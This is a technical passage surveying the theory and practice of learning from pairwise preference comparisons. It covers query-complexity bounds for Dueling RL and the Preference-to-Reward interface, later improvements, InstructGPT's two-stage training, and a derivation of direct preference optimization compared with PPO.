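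Producing the clips can be a bigger burden than labelling them, because the agent has to act out bad behaviour before anyone can reject it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* replaces clips with imagined outcomes. In a pandemic task, for instance, the judge would compare a long, strict lockdown with few critically ill patients to looser rules with more of them. The two outcomes never differ in more than two respects, which should make them easier to compare. So far the judgments have come only from a reward function and a language model, so nobody knows how consistent people's would be.

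## How many comparisons are needed: the theory of one-bit feedback

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 comparisons per task, and some later methods used up to 10,000. Such experiments show how many comparisons were enough for one task, but not how that number changes with more states, longer episodes or a different kind of judge. Theorists have tried to work this out by proving how well an algorithm is guaranteed to perform after a given number of comparisons.

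Sample complexity is the number of episodes the agent has to run before it finds a policy within some distance $\epsilon$ of the best one. Query complexity is the number of comparisons it has to ask for. Query complexity usually matters more, because the judge's time is usually scarcer than simulated episodes.

The two main proposals here, Dueling RL and the Preference-to-Reward interface, use comparisons instead of a reward signal. Both assume a hidden reward and estimate it from the comparisons, so they still use a reward model.

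### The first guarantees

This theory grew out of work on dueling bandits, where the learner directly chooses which two options to compare. In reinforcement learning, the learner can only choose two policies, and the judge compares trajectories randomly sampled by running them.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, credit the first regret analysis of this problem to Ellen Novoseller and colleagues in 2019. Novoseller's algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, keeps a probability distribution over the possible environments and rewards. In each round it draws two samples from that distribution, runs the best policy for each, and updates the distribution with the judge's answer. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the average loss per round approaches zero in the long run, but the result doesn't bound the loss after a fixed number of rounds, such as 1,000.

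In 2020, Yichong Xu and colleagues bounded the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy. Their method passes the comparisons to an existing dueling bandit algorithm. It doesn't need an explicit link function, but it assumes that preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time. The stochastic triangle inequality allows at most 80%, because A's margin over 50% against C can't exceed the sum of the other two margins, which are 10 and 20 points. Bradley–Terry predicts 78%, which satisfies both conditions.

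### Dueling RL

Pacchiano and colleagues proved a bound that holds after any number of rounds. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner chooses two policies and runs each for one episode of $H$ steps. The judge then returns one bit that identifies the winning trajectory.

The hidden score of a trajectory is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $s(\tau) = \phi(\tau)^\top w^*$. For a cleaning robot, the features could be the minutes taken and the dirt left behind. The learner can compute $\phi(\tau)$ but doesn't know the weights $w^*$. The judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these scores as the returns.

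A feature may depend on the whole trajectory and need not be a sum over steps. For example, a feature can record whether the agent treated both rooms the same way, which no Markov reward can express. The best policy may then have to depend on its past actions, so the learner is compared with policies that use the whole history.

Learning regret adds up how far the policies fall short of the best policy $\pi^*$ while the agent is learning:

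$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\, s(\pi^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s(\pi_t^1) + s(\pi_t^2)\big) \Big],$$

where $s(\pi)$ is the policy's expected score. If the best policy scores 10 and the two policies in this round score 8 and 6, the round adds 3. Both policies count because the agent really runs both. A regret proportional to $T$ would mean that the agent never improves. A regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ means that after 100 times as many rounds, the average loss per round is a tenth of what it was.

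The algorithm fits the weights to the answers by maximum likelihood, which gives an estimate $w_t$, and surrounds it with a confidence set that contains the true weights with high probability. Write $x_\ell = \phi(\tau_\ell^1) - \phi(\tau_\ell^2)$ for the difference in features between the two trajectories of round $\ell$. The set is

$$C_t = \Big\{ w : \sqrt{(w - w_t)^\top V_t\, (w - w_t)} \;\le\; 2\kappa\beta_t \Big\}, \qquad V_t = \kappa\lambda I + \sum_{\ell < t} x_\ell x_\ell^\top .$$

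Here $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable, $\beta_t$ grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{d \log t}$, and $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible score differences. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that the comparisons have tested and wide in the others. If the two options in every pair so far took equally long but left different amounts of dirt, the learner can estimate the weight on dirt quite well but the weight on time hardly at all.

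Next, the algorithm discards every policy that some other policy beats by more than the remaining uncertainty could explain. It then runs the two remaining policies whose expected features differ most in the directions it is least sure about. Regret stays low because, as far as the algorithm can tell, neither policy can be much worse than the best one, and comparing them reduces the largest remaining uncertainty.

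If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and treating $\kappa$ and the bounds on features and weights as constants. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states. A lower bound for a simpler problem, the linear bandit, also grows as $d\sqrt{T}$, so no algorithm could have a much better dependence on $d$ and $T$. To bring the average loss down to $\epsilon$, the learner needs about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, so ten times as many features require a hundred times as many comparisons.

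If it also has to learn the transitions, the bound becomes

$$\tilde{O}\Big(\kappa d\sqrt{T} \;+\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{|S||A|\,d\,TH} \;+\; H|S|\sqrt{|A|\,d\,TH}\Big),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The first term is the price of learning what the judge wants, and the other two are the price of learning how the environment works. With 10 features, 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, the first term is $10\kappa\sqrt{T}$ and the other two come to about $6{,}800\sqrt{T}$. The judge is the smaller problem here, unless $\kappa$ is in the hundreds.

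These bounds apply to the number of rounds but not to computing time. The search for the two policies runs over all history-dependent policies, whose number grows faster than exponentially with episode length.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Dueling RL is a new algorithm with its own proof, but Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) asked in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* whether preference-based learning needs new algorithms at all. Their Preference-to-Reward interface connects the judge to any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, the interface returns an estimate, querying the judge only when necessary.

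The interface starts with a class of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. It runs a random policy once to get a reference trajectory $\tau_0$. When the algorithm asks about a trajectory $\tau$, the interface does the following:

1. If it has already labelled $\tau$, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise it looks at what the remaining candidates predict for $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$. If all the predictions lie within $2\epsilon_0$ of each other, it returns one of them and doesn't ask the judge.
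3. If the candidates disagree by more than that, it asks the judge $m$ times to compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ and averages the answers.
4. It converts the average into a reward by running the link function backwards. If $\tau$ wins 73 times in 100, the logistic link gives a difference of about 1.
5. It removes every candidate whose squared errors on the labels obtained in this way add up to more than a set limit, and returns the new label.

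The labels measure rewards relative to $\tau_0$, a constant shift that doesn't affect the best policy.

Their main theorem on the interface requires a known link function whose slope is at least $\alpha > 0$ over the whole range of possible differences. It also requires a robust algorithm, meaning one that still finds an $\epsilon$-optimal policy if every reward label is wrong by up to $g(\epsilon)$. The algorithm then needs exactly as many episodes as it would with real rewards, plus

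$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

queries. The quantity $d_R$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class, roughly the number of mistakes a learner can make in the worst case before it has identified the function. For a reward that is linear in $d$ features, it is about $d$.

The number of queries doesn't depend on how long the algorithm trains. The algorithm asks the judge a batch of questions only when the candidates disagree, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen. If it asked about every episode, the number of queries would grow with training. Learning the whole reward in advance would require data from all the relevant parts of the environment, and collecting that data is at least as hard as solving the original problem.

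### What the interface costs

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods can solve preference-based problems "with small or no extra costs". This is correct for episodes, since the theorem requires no additional ones, but it does not extend to queries.

Their simplest example is a tabular problem, one with finitely many states and actions, in which the judge compares single state–action pairs by their immediate reward. The interface then needs about

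$$\frac{H^3|S||A|}{\epsilon^2} \text{ episodes} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{H^2|S|^2|A|^2}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2} \text{ queries}.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a problem with 20 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and rewards between 0 and 1 requires 80,000 episodes to find a policy that falls short of the best by at most 1 out of a possible 10. Single rewards differ by at most 1, and the logistic function has a slope of 0.197 at that difference, so $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 and the number of queries is about 17 million. At four seconds per query, a person would need 18,000 hours to answer them.

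The bound covers the worst problem of that size, so it is not a forecast for real tasks, which have structure that a neural network can exploit. Part of the bound also comes from treating the learning algorithm as a black box. When Wang and colleagues changed the internals of one algorithm to use comparisons directly, the number of queries grew only linearly with the eluder dimension of the reward class instead of with its cube, but it also depended on how hard the transitions are to learn.

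Having judges rank $K$ trajectories at once could in theory cut the number of queries by a factor of about $K$. The proof puts several copies of the same two trajectories in one ranking and treats the results as independent, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would rank the copies independently. The same doubt seems to apply to the basic interface. Someone who sees the same pair 100 times will probably repeat the first answer, so in practice the $m$ answers would have to come from different people.

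The much larger problem is $\alpha$. When the judge compares whole trajectories, the differences in return can be far greater than 1, and the logistic curve is almost flat out there. Its slope falls exponentially:

| Largest difference in return | Chance that the judge picks the better trajectory | $1/\alpha$ | $1/\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 5 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 10 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 23,000 |
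| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | $5 \times 10^8$ |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | $5 \times 10^8$ | $2 \times 10^{17}$ |

Over ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward can range from 0 to 10, and the query bound then includes a factor of about 500 million. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that $\alpha$ can shrink exponentially with episode length. So the claim of "small or no extra costs" holds for the queries only if the judge compares things of nearly equal value.

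A trajectory that is 10 better than the reference loses about 5 comparisons in 100,000, and one that is 9 better loses about 12, so telling them apart means waiting for very rare losses. If instead one were 1 better than the reference and the other equal to it, they would win 73% and 50% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would separate them.

Part of the factor comes from the proof. When almost all the answers agree, their average fluctuates less, and an analysis that uses this needs about $1/\alpha$ comparisons instead of $1/\alpha^2$. Work on learning regret shows the same improvement. The $\kappa$ in Dueling RL is essentially $1/\alpha$, and a regret proportional to $\kappa\sqrt{T}$ means that the number of rounds grows with $\kappa^2$. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds randomness to the agent's exploration and proves a bound with $\sqrt{\kappa}$, in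 line with other recent results, so the number of rounds grows only with $\kappa$. For a range of 10, this reduces the factor from 500 million to 22,000, though it still grows exponentially with the range.

### A better opponent

The interface compares everything with one trajectory from a random policy. As the agent improves, it wins nearly every comparison and learns less from each. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identified this as the cause of the exponential growth in the number of comparisons needed, and removed it by changing what the agent is compared with.

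The SE-POPO algorithm works in stages. In each stage, the agent explores responses that might have a good chance of beating a fixed opponent policy. The agent's policy at the end of the stage becomes the next opponent. If the opponent is far below the best policy, the best response would beat it almost every time. The agent only has to find responses that win nearly as often, and these must be better than the opponent's by at least a constant amount. After about $R_{\max}$ stages, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of rewards, the opponent is so good that the remaining comparisons are close, which makes them informative.

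The number of samples is then of order $d R_{\max}^7/\epsilon^2$, with a further factor for the size of the reward class. This was the first bound under Bradley–Terry to grow polynomially with the range, which earlier authors had expected to be impossible. With a range of 10, the seventh power is still 10 million, which is better than 500 million but worse than the 22,000 from the finer analysis. These comparisons are rough because the bounds have different constants. The polynomial bound clearly improves on the finer analysis only when the range is well above 20.

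The proof covers problems with a single decision, such as choosing one response to a prompt. Chen and colleagues leave open the case of tasks with several steps. In their experiments with a language model, they used a learned preference model as the judge. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on new prompts, compared with 72.4% for a version of DPO without the added exploration.

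### What no number of answers can settle

If the judge never makes a mistake, the link function is a step function. It is flat everywhere except at zero, so $\alpha$ is 0 and the bound is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that this is a real limit.

Suppose one drug leads to full recovery half the time and no improvement otherwise, while another always leads to partial recovery. If a doctor compares the three outcomes without error, the answers reveal their order but not how much better one is than another, so no number of these comparisons can show which drug is better.

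If a doctor's errors follow a known model, the sizes of the gaps in value between outcomes can be inferred from how often the doctor prefers one outcome to another. For example, if the doctor follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers full to partial recovery 62% of the time and partial recovery to no improvement 73% of the time, the gaps are about 0.5 and 1, so the drug with the certain result is better. If the two percentages were swapped, the gamble would be better.

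This only works if the learner knows the link function. In the example that Wang and colleagues use to prove it, the best of three outcomes beats the middle one with probability 0.7, the middle one beats the worst with probability 0.8, and the best beats the worst with probability 0.903. The logistic link explains these numbers with gaps of 0.847 and 1.386. Another link, a straight line that becomes less steep once the difference exceeds 0.3, explains them with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. Now offer a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. Under the logistic link the gamble is better if $p$ is above 0.621, and under the other link it is better if $p$ is above 0.6. With $p = 0.61$, the two explanations recommend different actions. (The paper prints the gamble with the probabilities reversed, and both links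 then favour the certain outcome.)

The two links lead to different choices for only a narrow band of gambles, and the wrong choice there is only slightly worse than the right one. Links that differ more could lead to different choices for more gambles. Either way, the result means that no method can guarantee finding the best policy from comparisons of single outcomes when the form of the judge's errors is unknown.

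### An unknown link function

A judge who compared the gambles themselves would avoid the problem, since the answer would directly show which is better. Zhang and Ying (2025) use a version of this idea in *Sign-SZPO*, where the judge compares two batches of $D$ trajectories, one from each policy, by average return. With large batches, the averages are close to the policies' true values, so the policy whose batches win more often is probably better. The link function can be any smooth increasing function that treats the two batches alike and has a positive slope at zero.

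The algorithm shifts all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and has the judge compare batches from the old and new policies $N$ times. If the new policy wins most of the comparisons, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction, and otherwise in the opposite one. It trains no reward model, though it still assumes a hidden return.

This method converges faster when the judge is more reliable, which corresponds to a steeper link function, because the learner needs only the sign of the difference between two policies, not its size. A more reliable judge makes the interface's task harder, because the interface has to recover exact rewards from the judge's mistakes, and there are fewer of them.

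However, the guarantee is weaker because the algorithm approaches a stationary policy, which no small change noticeably improves but which may not be the best policy overall. The algorithm also cannot reliably distinguish two policies whose values differ by less than about $H/\sqrt{D}$. With $H = 10$ steps and batches of $D = 100$ trajectories, this threshold is about 1, and halving it takes batches of 400. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average over a large batch.

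They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, with one pair of trajectories per update. The judge was a program that used either a logistic or a linear link. Their earlier algorithm, ZPG, always assumes a logistic link.

| | Half-cheetah, logistic judge | Half-cheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
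| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

On the half-cheetah task, ZPG's return fell by more than a fifth when it assumed the wrong link function, while Sign-SZPO's fell by about 3%. With the right link function, ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO. Batches of one were enough because these simulators have little randomness, so the experiment doesn't test the difficult case of a policy that usually wins but occasionally fails badly.

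### Learning from recorded data

So far the agent could run new policies and ask about the results. In offline learning, it has only existing data, such as a hospital's records of past treatments. The guarantees then depend on coverage, meaning how well the data represent what the best policy would do.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by

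$$C = \max_{h,\,s,\,a}\; \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)},$$

where $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\mu$ is the policy that produced the records. If the best policy gives a certain dose to 20% of patients in the third month and the records show it for 1%, the ratio is 20. $C$ is the largest such ratio. If the records never show something the best policy does, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The records may include any amount of bad treatment, provided they also include enough of the good.

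Their algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it evaluates each policy using rewards and values that fit the records but make the policy look bad, because it can't run experiments to check optimistic estimates. If each trajectory comes with only its total return, the algorithm needs about $H^4C/\epsilon^2$ trajectories. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm needs at least order $H^4/\epsilon^2$, even when $C$ is at most 2. When the records include a reward for every step, the lower bound is $H^3/\epsilon^2$. The additional factor of $H$ comes from the credit assignment problem. Their hardest example has one state per step, two actions and no randomness, so the only difficulty is finding out which steps contributed to the total.

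Replacing numerical feedback with Bradley–Terry comparisons does not change the dependence on $H$ and $C$, apart from constants that describe the comparison model. This is surprisingly good for one-bit feedback, but the constants depend on how the link function behaves over the full range of returns. With a logistic link, they presumably get worse as that range grows, just as $1/\alpha$ does.

Learning can take far more data if the goal isn't a sum over steps. Suppose a treatment succeeds only if all $H$ decisions are right, and the records show only whether it succeeded. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed can then grow as $2^H$, again with good coverage and no randomness in the environment. By their formula, an algorithm needs more than 260,000 trajectories for 20 decisions and more than 260 million for 30 before it is sure to do reasonably well. Nearly all the records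 are failures, and a failure doesn't show which decision was wrong. Comparisons based on those outcomes can't help, since anyone with the records could generate them.

Recorded data can also reduce the number of new comparisons needed. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a policy that imitates expert demonstrations and improves it with comparisons. When the transitions are known, its regret bound contains the factor $\sqrt{\log(1 + T|S|/n)}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. For a fixed number of rounds $T$, this factor shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The bound for Dueling RL has no such factor because that method starts without recorded data.

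### Several judges, none of them perfect

Real collections of comparisons come from many people. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, models each rater's competence and combines the raters' recorded comparisons with new experience. The algorithm samples from a distribution over rewards and transitions, as Dueling Posterior Sampling does. Its guarantee concerns simple regret, which measures how far the final policy falls short of the optimal one and excludes reward lost during learning.

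Raters can also differ from the intended goal in ways that don't average out, for example because they all prefer a robot that looks graceful. Shi and colleagues study $M$ sources that each answer one comparison in each of $K$ episodes. In every episode, a source's probability of preferring the agent's trajectory may differ from that of an ideal judge, and the differences over all episodes add up to at most $\omega$ for each source. Their algorithm has a regret of order

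$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega,$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. They measure regret by how often the agent beats a fixed reference policy and not by its return, and they assume a known link function.

With 10,000 episodes and sources that are off by one percentage point each time, $\omega$ is 100. Increasing the number of sources from 4 to 100 reduces the first term from 50 to 10, while the second stays at 100. Twenty-five times as many labels therefore reduce the total by about a quarter, because averaging over more sources reduces random mistakes but not a shared bias.

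Ignoring the bias can be far worse. An algorithm that pools all the labels and treats them as correct on average can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$, up to a maximum of $K$. In this example that is 10,000, so the algorithm may learn nothing useful. It assigns high confidence to a biased estimate and keeps acting on it. The algorithm of Shi and colleagues avoids this by giving less weight to episodes where its uncertainty about the comparison was high, which keeps the errors from compounding.

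Even then, a constant error of one percentage point adds 0.01 to the regret in every episode. The average regret can fall to zero only if the sources become more accurate over time, and collecting more labels from the same people doesn't improve their accuracy.

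## Language models: reward-model training and direct preference optimization

The regret bound for Dueling RL has one term for learning the judge's preferences and two terms for learning how the environment works. With a language model, only the preferences have to be learned. The environment is already known, because adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text.

Researchers train language models on comparisons in two main ways. The first is to fit a reward model to the comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips of robots. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

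### RLHF and PbRL as names

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the term reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) appeared around 2021 as another name for learning behaviour from relative feedback, and usage has been inconsistent since. Christiano and colleagues called their method preference-based, but later authors cite their paper as a founding work of RLHF. Some authors reserve the term preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) for methods that learn a policy directly, whereas Wirth and colleagues also include methods that learn a utility function first. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader field, with PbRL covering comparisons and rankings and RLHF adding feedback such as numerical ratings, corrections and comments in ordinary language. Akrour treats the names as synonyms and notes that "RLHF" is mostly used for training language models.

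Papers that compare "RLHF" with DPO use "RLHF" to mean only training with a separate reward model. DPO also learns from human feedback, so "two-stage training" is a clearer name for the reward-model method.

### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two ways to fit this into the framework of states and actions:

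| | The whole answer is one action | Each token is one action |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt | the prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Possible actions | all possible answers | all tokens in the vocabulary |
| Transition | none | adds the chosen token to the text |
| Hidden reward | for the answer | for the finished answer, with nothing before it |

The first view is a dueling bandit in which the prompt sets the scene. It has very many actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. In the second view, the transitions are deterministic and known, and the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is simply the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

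$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

This removes several difficulties of the general problem. The learner doesn't have to explore to learn what its actions do. An answer never turns out badly by chance, as a cancer treatment can. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the judge can't favour one because it started from a better situation.

Treating a whole response as one action leaves the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each token contributed to the reward. In robot tasks, researchers usually assume that the reward is a sum over steps, which often gives the agent useful guidance along the way. A single reward for the whole response doesn't provide that guidance. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one remedy, which divides the reward among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weight on each.

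*SP3O* notes that DPO and similar methods extend to tasks with many steps only if the transitions are deterministic and the judge compares full trajectories from the same starting state. The transitions are no longer deterministic when something other than the model, such as a user replying mid-conversation, decides part of the trajectory.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied two-stage training to GPT-3, a model that the company OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and about 40 contractors supplied the human data. The resulting model, InstructGPT, went through three steps:

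1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by supervised learning. This data set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts for which there were no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a policy gradient algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

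Ranking saves labour because one ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. The rankings together contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, compared with the 5,500 that Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game. But pairs from the same ranking are similar, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

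The reward model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), even when the language model had 175 billion. The smaller size saved computation, and training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

In the third step, the reward for an answer was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from step 1. The second part is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It charges the model for making an answer more probable than it was under the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the price.

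Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Part of this gain comes from the demonstrations in step 1. But contractors also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, so the comparisons made a large difference too.

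Two contractors who had supplied training data agreed about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors in its training data with 72% accuracy and those of other contractors with 70%, so it had learned more than the tastes of particular people. However, Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure matches the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, not to human values in general.

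InstructGPT's training does without a reward signal from the environment, but it uses a reward model and assumes a hidden reward behind the rankings.

### Deriving DPO

In two-stage training, the developer trains a separate reward model, then repeatedly samples answers from the language model and scores them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same objective leads to a loss that a developer can minimise by ordinary supervised learning.

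The derivation starts from the objective of InstructGPT's third step, for any reward function $r$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right].$$

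Now define a new policy by multiplying each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta = \log \pi^* + \log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

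$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x) \Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi^*)$ over answers sampled from $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best policy is $\pi^*$.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are 2.72 and 1, so the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it does so 88% of the time. The derivation needs deterministic transitions because the formula moves probability freely from one finished answer to another, which no policy could do if chance decided part of the text.

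The formula isn't practical as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Since both answers respond to the same prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Write $y_w$ for the answer that the judge preferred, $y_l$ for the other, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function. Now replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, and write $g_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The DPO loss is then

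$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\, g_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, g_\theta(y_l) \big) \Big].$$

Suppose that, for one pair of answers, training with $\beta = 0.1$ has made the preferred answer $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as under the reference policy, and the other answer $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ times as probable. The two log-ratios are +2 and −1, so the margin is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3$. The predicted probability of the judge's choice is therefore $\sigma(0.3) = 0.57$, and the loss is 0.55.

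A prediction of 0.57 is modest for such large changes in probability. If judges prefer one answer 73% of the time, the margin must be 1 to match them, so the log-ratios must differ by 10. The ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's must then grow by a factor of 22,000, or about 10% per token over 100 tokens.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get the most weight. In the example, the margin is 0.3, so $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is 0.43. If the log-ratios were swapped, it would be 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

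### The reward inside the policy

DPO needs neither a reward signal nor a separate reward model, but its loss is derived from the Bradley–Terry model, so it still assumes a hidden reward. Like a reward model, it therefore can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Methods that drop the hidden reward have to treat training as a game between policies.

The trained model also provides a reward function, since $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can be used to score any answer. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality in principle. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Among all the rewards that differ only by such an amount, exactly one has this form, and DPO selects it.

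### The first comparisons with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model continued film reviews, and the true reward was a classifier's score for positive sentiment. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO used the true reward.

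In another experiment, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. When human raters compared the two methods' summaries with each other, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons against human-written summaries and PPO 26%.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes DPO's early advantage to a weak reward model, which had started from a small network and trained for only three passes over the data. This may explain part of the gap, but PPO also lost to DPO when it had the true reward, so PPO's optimisation must have been part of the problem.

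Later experiments have often favoured two-stage training. Shi and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. In one, by Hamish Ivison's group, PPO could beat DPO if the reward model was good, and in the other, the comparison by Xu, Fu and colleagues, PPO beat DPO with a perfect reward signal.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why an advantage for two-stage training is puzzling. A reward model contains no information about the judge beyond what is in the comparisons, and fitting it may lose some. Sampling new answers from the language model and scoring them with the reward model can't add any.

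In an idealised case, two-stage training, which first fits a reward model, provably produces the same policy as direct training, for any number of comparisons. This requires that the reward models can represent exactly those rewards that correspond to some policy, and that both stages find the true optimum of their objectives. With a reference policy, the theorem also requires that the language model can represent the best policy.

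Shi and colleagues worked out what happens with unlimited data when a model can't represent what it is supposed to learn:

| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| The language model can represent the best policy | both routes are optimal | DPO is at least as good |
| The language model can't | two-stage training is at least as good | either can win; they tie if both models have the same limits |

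The lower left case is the least obvious, since DPO has the same data and the same language model. A small example shows what goes wrong. Let three answers have true rewards of 3, 0 and −3, let the reference policy give each a probability of one third, and let $\beta = 1$. Suppose the language model can learn only one of two policies:

| | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Reward minus KL penalty | DPO loss per comparison |
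|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 1.85 | 0.61 |
| Policy 2 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.60 | 0.23 |

Two-stage training with an accurate reward model selects policy 1, which has the higher value. DPO selects policy 2, because policy 1 ranks the middle answer below the worst one and so gets a third of the comparisons wrong. That mistake has little effect in use because policy 1 rarely gives either answer, but DPO's loss counts every comparison in the data, including those between answers a good policy would avoid.

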